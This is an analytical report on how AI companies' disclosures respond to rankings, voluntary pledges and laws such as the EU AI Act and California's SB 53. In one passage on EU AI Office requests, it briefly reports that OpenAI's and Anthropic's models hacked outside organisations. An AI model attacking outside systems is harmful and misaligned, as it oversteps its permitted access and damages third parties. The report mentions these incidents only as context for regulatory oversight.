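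### Size and the Frontier Model Forum

The final scores average 41.0 for the six established companies and 40.4 for the seven start-ups. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap, 46.4 against 35.6. The 46.4 matches the final scores only if xAI counts as a start-up, although they list it as established because it now includes the social network X. The comparison depends on how xAI is classified, because counting it as a start-up widens the gap from less than 1 point to 9.

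The averages for computing are just as fragile. Without the question about whose computers a company used, established companies earned 19% of the remaining points and start-ups 21%. IBM earned eight of the established companies' nine points, and Writer earned eight of the start-ups' 12.

Forum membership is a better indicator of a company's position in the industry than size alone. Members scored between 31 and 46, and the other companies between 14 and 95. The two groups' averages are close, but the median member scored 39 and the median non-member 29. Members did much worse than the others upstream and slightly better downstream. Wan and colleagues suggest that smaller companies are more willing to describe how they build models, while the Forum's members have the staff to write detailed policies.

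They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Their explanation is that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. That is plausible, because a famous company at the bottom of a ranking attracts bad publicity, while few people would choose a chatbot because its maker came second. Microsoft, the sixth member at the time, avoided being ranked by declining to take part. But these companies also all have valuable methods to protect and large legal departments, so they might disclose similar amounts even if none of them cared about its rank.

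Anthropic and OpenAI are the most alike of the Forum's members. They had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, although neither earned the point on 52 of those. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned only two that Anthropic missed, for its scheme to reward people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models with similar abilities to consumers and businesses, and they earned equal points for capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's 11-point lead comes from smaller differences in other areas, including usage data, access for researchers, data sources and usage policies. OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic did not, which should have favoured OpenAI. The companies' known incentives don't easily explain the lead, so discretionary choice is a reasonable explanation, though OpenAI's larger consumer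 business may also have played a part.

Meta is the exception among the members, as its results match those of each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators. It was the only member whose flagship model had open weights and the only one that Wan and colleagues classed as a consumer company.

### The burden on small companies

In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault argues that disclosure rules are hardest on start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the question. If a law punishes mistakes, a company has to check every statement carefully. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a start-up may have none. Rules that differ between states add to the work, and Perault expects a few large companies to end up dominating the industry.

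Writer and AI21 Labs are start-ups, yet they scored 72 and 66, well above Google, Amazon and Meta. They answered 100 questions in at most six weeks, and AI21 Labs gained another 19 points by corresponding with the researchers afterwards. A start-up that wants to disclose a lot has the resources to collect the information.

But their scores don't refute Perault, who objects to legal requirements. Neither company risked a fine for a wrong answer on the index's questionnaire, and both could leave any question blank. Perault welcomes voluntary disclosure and thinks companies could compete to offer the most useful information. Some evidence also suggests that small companies find disclosure harder. Among the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed, those without legal departments were especially cautious, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. But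 Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which don't lack staff, also declined.

Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet with the training data's cutoff date, the release date, supported languages, the company's headquarters location, a link to the terms of service and perhaps standard test scores. It would be cheap for a start-up to produce but would add little to baseline practice, which already includes terms of use and capability results.

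### How much is left for choice?

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses statistically accounts for about 62% of the variance in total scores. If customer type caused that difference, the other 38% would come from everything else, including discretionary choice. More than half of that 38% comes from IBM, which scored far above the other companies that sell mainly to businesses, and Amazon, which scored far below them.

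Customers may not be the cause, though, because the same companies share other traits. To separate these, the next table compares companies that differ in only one of five traits: selling mainly to businesses, open weights, Forum membership, an American headquarters and writing their own reports.

| The only trait that differs | With the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | Amazon 39 | Google 41, OpenAI 35 |
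| Open weights | IBM 95 | Writer 72 |
| Open weights | Meta 31 | Google 41, OpenAI 35 |
| Open weights | Alibaba 26, DeepSeek 32 | Mistral 18 |
| Forum member | Amazon 39 | Writer 72 |
| Forum member | Anthropic 46 | Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |
| American headquarters | IBM 95 | AI21 Labs 66 |
| American headquarters | Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | Mistral 18 |
| Wrote its own report | Google 41, OpenAI 35 | Anthropic 46 |

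No trait consistently raises the score. Selling mainly to businesses gave Amazon no real advantage over Google and OpenAI. Forum members score far below Writer but far above Midjourney and xAI. Business customers may encourage disclosure only at companies that aren't guarding one of the most advanced models. That would fit the economic theory that companies stay silent when disclosure would harm them too much, but the comparison rests on Amazon alone.

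Alibaba and DeepSeek share all five traits, as do Google and OpenAI, and Midjourney and xAI. Scores within these pairs differ by 6, 6 and 0 points respectively, while two companies picked at random from the index differ by 27 on average. Companies in similar positions disclosed similar amounts, which is evidence against the claim that choice explains most of the variation.

The evidence from these pairs isn't conclusive, partly because none of them includes a high scorer. Some of the traits are also company decisions, such as whether to release weights, join the Forum or spend weeks on a questionnaire. A company that values openness is probably more likely to release its weights and spend the time on a questionnaire. Comparing only companies that made the same decisions therefore hides some of the influence of company choice that the comparison is meant to detect.

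Thirteen companies are too few to settle the question. Five yes-or-no traits make 32 possible combinations, and the companies in the index fill only ten. Adding a sixth trait, such as whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice, would separate Midjourney from xAI and leave only two matched pairs. The comparisons also leave out differences that probably matter, such as how advanced a company's model is.

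Changes at a single company are better evidence that disclosure is a choice, because its customers, size and location rarely change much in a year. IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31, although both companies wrote their own reports in both years. The questions changed between the two years, but both companies faced the same new ones, so the revision can't easily explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. IBM seems to have worked hard at its answers, since nearly all of them follow the format of the researchers' examples. Meta didn't disclose some details for Llama 4 that it had disclosed for Llama 2, such as which behaviours it had trained the model to avoid.

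## Does disclosure change when a law takes effect?

A new law allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than one company's yearly scores because it starts on a known date and covers many companies at once. The EU's rule on training summaries is especially useful because the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, a year before the fines, so researchers can separate the effect of the duty from the effect of the penalty. But the rule covers every leading developer, so there is no exempt group to show what would have happened without it.

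### The EU's training summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies described their training data in a short passage of the model card, much as they had for earlier models, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an analysis by the European policy group Open Future. Mistral did the same in its technical documentation. None of these passages came close to meeting the Commission's template, so the duty alone had barely changed what the three companies disclosed.

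*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported on five early summaries, none of them from the leading developers. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Swiss AI's Apertus, which got straight A's. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small research teams could write an adequate summary, well-funded companies certainly could.

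The leading developers started to publish as the fines approached.

| When | Summaries found | New publishers included |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 5 | Swiss AI, Hugging Face, Microsoft |
| June or July 2026 | 11 models from seven providers | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, MiniMax |
| Autumn 2026 | 80 | ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek |

The second row comes from a dataset of the summaries that Kieran Maynard compiled for a personal website. The last two come from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a Dublin research group whose work builds on the March study. One is from its August post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the other is from its live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of the growth reflects new models and better searching, since AIAL often found summaries only by accident. OpenAI,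 for instance, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. But better searching can't explain why most leading developers went from a paragraph in a model card to the official template within a few months.

Most of the summaries are thin. In August, AIAL's grades averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template calls for the main web domains a developer scraped, but no provider had named any. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a publisher can't tell which of its pages went into a model. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, so it's unclear whether it did. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones for related models, often showing differences between them.

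Some of the vagueness comes from the template, which has developers give the size of their data in a few broad bands. Maynard thinks this means no single summary can tell a reader much. AIAL also campaigns for fuller disclosure, and its grades reflect its own reading of "sufficiently detailed", which the AI Office may not share. But the missing domain names are an omission on any reading.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that one set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary or had not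 answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine. The Commission has not named the recipients. However, AIAL could find no summary from ByteDance, Tencent or DeepSeek on 7 August, and each now has at least one, as one would expect if the requests worked.

Another set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received them after their models hacked outside organisations, because the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The answers go to the AI Office, so the public may learn nothing from them. But Anthropic disclosed the incidents before the requests and published its detailed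 analyses after them, which makes it harder to attribute the analyses to choice alone.

### Small developers on Hugging Face

Most people who publish models have no legal department. To see how they responded to the AI Act, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the cards of every public model, dataset and demo application on Hugging Face. The search covered items created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the fines began. Two people classified the matches by hand and removed the false ones, many of which concerned Arosi, a language whose official code is "aia".

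Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 mentioned the Act. About 81% of those contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often a single sentence. Some owners affirmed that their model complied, and others said that users in the EU were responsible for following the Act. Few explained how they complied. In nine cards, owners claimed that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. At least one of these claims misstated the law by treating a computing figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as a threshold in the Act itself.

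These numbers don't measure compliance, because more than half of the cards belong to datasets and demos, many of the models are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose, and a developer can follow the Act without naming it. Even among the two million model cards, only 1,012 (0.05%) mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that many publishers may be relying on the exemption for open-source models, although a model doesn't qualify just by being published on Hugging Face.

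Developers can also respond to a law by withdrawing a model. In one discussion thread, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, wrote that they had retired the models partly in anticipation of the AI Act. Withdrawing an old model may take less work than documenting it.

### California's two laws

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. By 22 January, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted descriptions of their training data. The descriptions were general and stuck closely to the statute's wording, "high-level summary", according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). They added little to the general descriptions already in the companies' system cards.

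In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic met the deadline for a California law that carries small penalties, but neither had yet filed the EU summary that had been due for new models since August 2025. California required a loose description, while the EU required the names of datasets and domains. Disclosure seems to depend on how much a rule requires as well as how severe its penalties are.

xAI brought the main court challenge to AB 2013, arguing in part that the law is vague. That argument would not work against the EU's rule, which provides a form to fill in. AIAL lists EU summaries for two xAI models, Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice.

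SB 53, the safety law, is harder to test because the largest companies were already doing much of what it requires. One of the statute's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, is that the major developers had voluntarily made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all reporting was consistent or sufficient. Any effect of the law should therefore show up mainly at companies that published less, such as Meta and xAI. Both now publish cards for their main models. The law may be part of the reason xAI's cards have become much fuller, although the company published its Grok 4 card a month before SB 53 passed.

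The visible change at companies that already had frameworks is that they published a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. The news site TensorFeed sees a pattern in which a company can revise the voluntary document whenever it likes but can't quietly retreat from the one written for the statute.

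Keeping the compliance framework separate from the voluntary policy gives lawyers a reason to keep the legal document short. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so every extra promise in that document could lead to a fine. The same promise is probably safer in a voluntary policy. Readers who want to know what a company has bound itself to do now have to compare two texts.

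*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says California has yet to settle how much detail the legally required disclosures need, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the state checks the claims. The report's summary mentions no enforcement action. Several of its contributors have since moved to employers with a stake in the outcome, including OpenAI, Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

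### Companies that signed the Code of Practice

In the 2025 index, companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code averaged 45 points and the others 34. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 38, and the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 4. These averages include xAI among the signatories, although it signed only the safety chapter. Counting it as a non-signatory widens the gap to 19 points, or 11 without IBM.

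The Code can't have caused much of this gap. The EU published the final text in July 2025, three months after the index team began collecting reports, mostly about models already on sale. Drafts had circulated since late 2024, so some companies may have prepared early. More likely, companies signed because they already did much of what the Code involves. Wan and colleagues found that the signatories' lead came mostly from downstream questions, such as those on usage policies, which a company can easily answer if it has already written the policy.

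The German benchmark gives a similar result. Dalerci and colleagues found that models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, against 26.3 for the rest. The signatories did better on use and deployment but worse on training data, computing and energy. The benchmark also awards up to two points for signing the Code, which could account for the whole gap.

A better test is whether signatories have since done what the law requires. The next table compares the 13 companies in the index with AIAL's tracker. The grades are for transparency, and AIAL has not yet graded some of the summaries it counts.

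| Company | Index score, 2025 | Signed the Code | EU summaries found | Grades | Models that lack one, according to AIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | 0 | None | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | 0 | None | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No | 0 | None | None listed |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | 9 | C, C+ | 6 |
| Google | 41 | Yes | 2 | C+ | 14 |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | 1 | C+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | 7 | C+ | 4 |
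| DeepSeek | 32 | No | 1 | D+ | None listed |
| Meta | 31 | No | 3 | C | None listed |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | 0 | None | None listed |
| Mistral | 18 | Yes | 5 | C | 2 |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | 1 | D | None listed |
| xAI | 14 | In part | 2 | C, C+ | None listed |

Signing doesn't predict compliance well. Meta refused to sign and has three summaries, while IBM and Writer signed and have none that AIAL could find. The last column is preliminary, and a blank there doesn't prove that a company has complied. Google's count of 14 may be too high if Google means its family-wide documents to cover some of those models. Anthropic's six are all older than the Claude models with summaries, which suggests the company started with its newer releases and never wrote summaries for the older ones.

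The Code may have had more effect on which risks companies look for. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation (the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour in damaging ways) to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. Two months earlier, the Code had listed harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess. California's law can't be the reason, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. Google might have made the change anyway, but the timing and close match in subject make the Code a likely influence.

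### Does the law raise disclosure or flatten it?

The law raised disclosure among the companies that used to disclose least. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points in the 2025 index for disclosing how they acquired their data, and all three now have EU summaries, though modest ones. A general move towards openness is unlikely to be the cause, because Islam and Zaman's audit found that voluntary information about pretraining was shrinking more often than growing.

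The table also suggests that the large companies decided to do just enough. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had index scores from 14 to 46, yet their summaries all earned a C or a C+. Of the 64 summaries that AIAL has graded, 15 got a B or better. Most of those came from small European developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France, but one came from Nvidia. The large companies have far more staff than Pleias, so they probably could have earned higher grades too.

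There is little sign that the law led the companies that used to publish most to replace their fuller voluntary accounts with a thin official one, partly because most large developers had already stopped describing their data in any depth. IBM has the most to cut, and AIAL found no summary for its recent Granite models. IBM may have published one that AIAL missed, or may think its other documents are sufficient. Either way, the missing summary doesn't show that IBM has become more secretive, although it could expose the company to a fine.

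Some companies also disclose before a law requires it. On the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed a frontier safety bill, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which it had designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed the bill, so it wasn't trying to block it. The governor signed the bill in July. Unlike the other two laws, it requires yearly outside audits. A company that expects to face three similar laws has an interest in writing one document for all of them and in encouraging other states to pass similar laws.

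AIAL lists Microsoft's summaries for Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3, models released in 2023 and 2024. Models that old don't need a summary until August 2027, so these are voluntary for now. Early summaries can still be poor. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4, another 2024 model, has the lowest grades on the tracker, with a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

OpenAI's behaviour fits more than one explanation. It was early with its governance framework, which mostly required it to reorganise policies it already had. It was late with the EU's training summary, which required it to reveal something about its data, and it published only the minimum. Companies seem to disclose early when doing so takes little effort and makes them look good, and to wait until they can be fined when the information could help a competitor or a plaintiff.

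### Can data disclosure achieve its aims?

More summaries help only if someone can use them. Shen and colleagues doubt that current data rules can achieve what legislators want, partly because the information the rules require doesn't match their stated aims, as the table illustrates.

| What someone wants to know | What would answer the question | Do current rules provide it publicly? |
|---|---|---|
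| Whether the training data includes any personal information | A general description | Yes, in California |
| Whether it includes their own information or work | A way to search the dataset | No |
| Whether it represents the people the model will affect | A large random sample or the full dataset | No |
| How the developer treated the people who labelled it | Details of the workers and their pay | No |

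Even a perfect answer about whether a dataset is representative might not tell people whether the model is fair. A model trained on representative data can still be unfair, and a developer can sometimes make up for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight in training.

Shen and colleagues also doubt that anyone will check the disclosures. Advocates often compare AI documentation to the nutrition labels on food, but American regulators have not reliably ensured that those labels are accurate. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal food agencies later stopped random checks, and the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

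Summaries of AI training data are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a juice but can't reliably recover a dataset from a finished model. Shen and colleagues want one agency clearly in charge, with enough resources and with penalties that match the scale of a violation. The EU comes much closer to this than California, whose AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. That difference fits the record so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic eventually disclosed more detail in response to the EU's rule than to California's.

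The warning that developers might rationally ignore AB 2013 has not held up so far. OpenAI and Anthropic complied, probably because a general description gave plaintiffs almost nothing to use. So developers may widely comply with a weak rule while the public still learns very little.

The EU summaries support the complaint about usefulness. AIAL gave every summary it graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a D+ for usefulness. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, got an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness for its Kolibri-1 model, so a company can complete the form thoroughly and still not give an author enough information to act on. A tool for searching the dataset would help the author more, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be costly to provide and might reveal how a developer builds its training data.

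## Do pledges, rankings and outside evaluators raise disclosure, and does the gain last?

Governments have collected public promises from AI companies, researchers have ranked the companies, and since October 2026 a team of outside evaluators has worked inside one of them. None of these methods can lead to a fine, so the results show what companies volunteer when asked. Companies published new facts in response, but many disclosed less a year later.

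### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations.

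Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, and companies that had signed earlier tended to do better. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, two of the researchers, also work on the transparency index, which inspired the scoring method.

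Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well without saying how. Some signatories also build few models of their own and had little to guard.

We can't tell from the scores whether signing changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. Most of the early signatories were leading developers, which had other reasons to publish safety tests. Their lead also depends on what is scored. OpenAI scored 83% on the White House promises but only 35 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index. A third of the index's points are for data, computing and other inputs that the promises don't mention.

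Companies later disclosed more about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their precautions well enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues think the index prompted some of these disclosures. IBM earned the point after scoring zero on the promise to protect weights in the White House study, so being asked directly may have prompted it to disclose more than the promise did. Meta had also scored zero and still earned nothing, although it answered the same questionnaire. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold other facts, but both earned this point, so it seems possible to describe precautions in general terms without helping thieves.

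Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it. The G7 countries have tried something similar. They agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, and the OECD developed a framework for reporting on it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu have submitted reports, as have some advisory firms and research institutions.

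The OECD's analysis of the reports is mostly favourable. It finds that many organisations use increasingly sophisticated tests and that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, but that few other organisations have adopted watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content. These conclusions rely on organisations' descriptions of themselves, though the shared form makes those descriptions easier to compare. A Microsoft executive welcomed the form as a way to streamline reporting, which matters to a company that expects many governments to ask similar questions.

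### What companies reveal when researchers ask

The transparency index gives better evidence of cause and effect, because its researchers recorded which facts companies made public during the scoring for the 2024 edition. In October 2023 they scored ten developers on information that was already public, and the average was 37 out of 100. For the 2024 edition they kept the same 100 questions but asked developers to write reports answering them. The 14 that did so averaged 58.

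*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and had emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

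Some gains were easy to achieve. Scores for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several developers stated that they had not used outside workers. Only one developer that had used outside workers disclosed their wages. Scores for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, and no developer earned a point for disclosing which industries or how many people its model affected. The questionnaire worked best on facts that companies had never bothered to publish and had little effect on disclosure of facts that could expose them to lawsuits.

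A ranking might also work by embarrassing companies, which may have happened in face recognition. In 2017, researchers showed that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When researchers retested a year later, all three companies had reduced the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those first found in the other three.

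The same comparison for the index doesn't show an effect from being ranked. In 2024 the eight developers from the first edition averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. Answering the questionnaire seems to have mattered more than having been ranked before. This is weak evidence, though, because the newcomers could have studied the first edition, and four of the six had released open weights, which tends to raise scores. Bommasani and colleagues are also cautious about cause and effect, since companies seldom explain why they change and usually have several reasons. They expect the index to help mainly by drawing attention to companies' disclosures and giving employees who want more openness a concrete target.

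In 2025, correspondence with the researchers still raised the average score by almost ten points. But only seven companies wrote reports, half as many as in 2024, even though the researchers contacted 23 companies instead of 19. All seven had also written one in 2024. Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI were among those that stopped.

The Future of Life Institute's safety ranking also relies partly on a survey. Five leading companies answered it for the first time for the December 2025 edition, which gave the public "critical new information", according to the institute's own announcement (Cumming 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). For the July 2026 edition, four of the nine companies didn't answer.

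### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The 2025 index average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Only nine questions stayed the same, and the list of companies changed too. The table shows the nine companies in both editions, with 2023 scores for the six that were also in the first.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
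| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all nine | – | 55 | 49 |

These nine companies' scores fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the overall drop of 17. The rest comes from changes in which developers were on the list. The five that left after 2024 (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the group behind StarCoder) averaged about 63 that year, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Most of the fall is therefore not evidence that any company became more secretive.

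Still, seven of the nine companies' scores fell, by an average of about 15 points. Stricter questions probably explain some of this, but IBM and Writer faced the same questions and gained 31 and 16 points. Mistral fell the most, by 37 points, partly because it chose not to write a report.

The six companies with scores for all three years averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they kept about seven of the 18 points they had gained. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of that net gain. Anthropic finished ten points above its 2023 score and Google one point above, but Meta and OpenAI finished well below theirs, falling from the top two of the six to the bottom two. They fell even though they wrote their own reports in 2025, whereas the researchers had relied on public documents in 2023.

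Individual facts are better evidence of lost transparency, because they don't depend on which companies are ranked or how strict the other questions are. The table lists some that Wan and colleagues identified.

| Company | Subject | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Whose computers it used | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
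| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage policy | Human reviewers and automated systems find misuse, which leads to warnings, suspensions or bans | The model can refuse to use its image tool for prompts that may break the rules |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips |
| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Customers get notice and time to switch | It publishes no versioning policy, but labels each model with a lifecycle stage |
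| Mistral | Model weights | Open | Closed |

The causes differ by company. Mistral changed what it was selling, so its flagship's weights were no longer available. Meta didn't write a technical report for Llama 4, and it stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who created data. Competition or lawsuits can't as easily explain why OpenAI didn't name its computing provider, since most companies in the index named theirs and OpenAI had done so for an earlier model.

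In most of these cases the company left its earlier disclosures in place but didn't give the same details for the next model. Pretraining information tended to disappear the same way in Islam and Zaman's audit. An index can miss part of this decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between the two makers. The answer was vaguer, but the score for that question didn't change.

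Wan and colleagues link the losses to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That shift puts pressure on all the companies and fits the direction in which most of them moved, but it can't explain why IBM and Writer, which are no less commercial, moved in the opposite direction.

### Promises that companies later rewrite

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped published pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this moving the goalposts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

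The same four companies and xAI had also published fuller safety frameworks as US and EU legal deadlines approached. A checklist that gives a point for having a framework would therefore show no loss, or even a gain, while the promises in it weakened. The institute's grades are expert opinions, but readers can check this finding against the frameworks.

That takes work, so most readers depend on the company's own account of what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how complete these accounts are. For the 12 developers that had published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Zhu collected every available version. Seven developers had published more than one. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what would happen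 as a result.

Eight of the revisions, by six companies, came with a list of changes or an announcement. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 30% of the changes, the company's account didn't mention even the general subject. For another 34%, it named the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. About a third of the changes were clear to someone who read only the account. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

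Of 306 changes to existing commitments across the 12 revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But companies also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than strengthening them, failing to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

Two companies' descriptions of changes to their frameworks could mislead readers. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its speed. A later version referred only to "historical rates", yet the announcement said the company had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next one left outside evaluation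 to the company's discretion, but none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

Anthropic is the only company that publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, which it has done for five of its seven revisions. The practice takes little effort and gives competitors no useful information, but it makes weakened promises easy to find, so it is one of the better candidates for voluntary openness. But Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. In the announcement, it explained at length why it had loosened commitments to act alone, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

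Zhu's percentages are rough. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed part of it and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Other Claude models agreed closely about which commitments had become weaker, but less about whether a company had announced a change. The result also falls from 64% to 49% if the text is divided into whole sections rather than smaller units. Readers can usually find a "silent" change by comparing the two versions. However, outsiders can't check the list of changes in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, because it covers four versions and the company has withdrawn the first three.

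SB 53 hasn't obviously helped. Companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but that is too few revisions to show a trend. The law requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but the company can do so with a general explanation that doesn't list every promise it altered. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each altered promise and say whether it has become stronger or weaker.

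### Evaluators with inside access

Outsiders can compare published documents but can't see the evidence behind them, so companies have begun to give evaluators private information and let them publish their conclusions. METR, for example, reviewed the section on models that automate AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

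The review seems to have affected what Anthropic told the public. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't verify this, but they do learn whether METR considered the missing material important.

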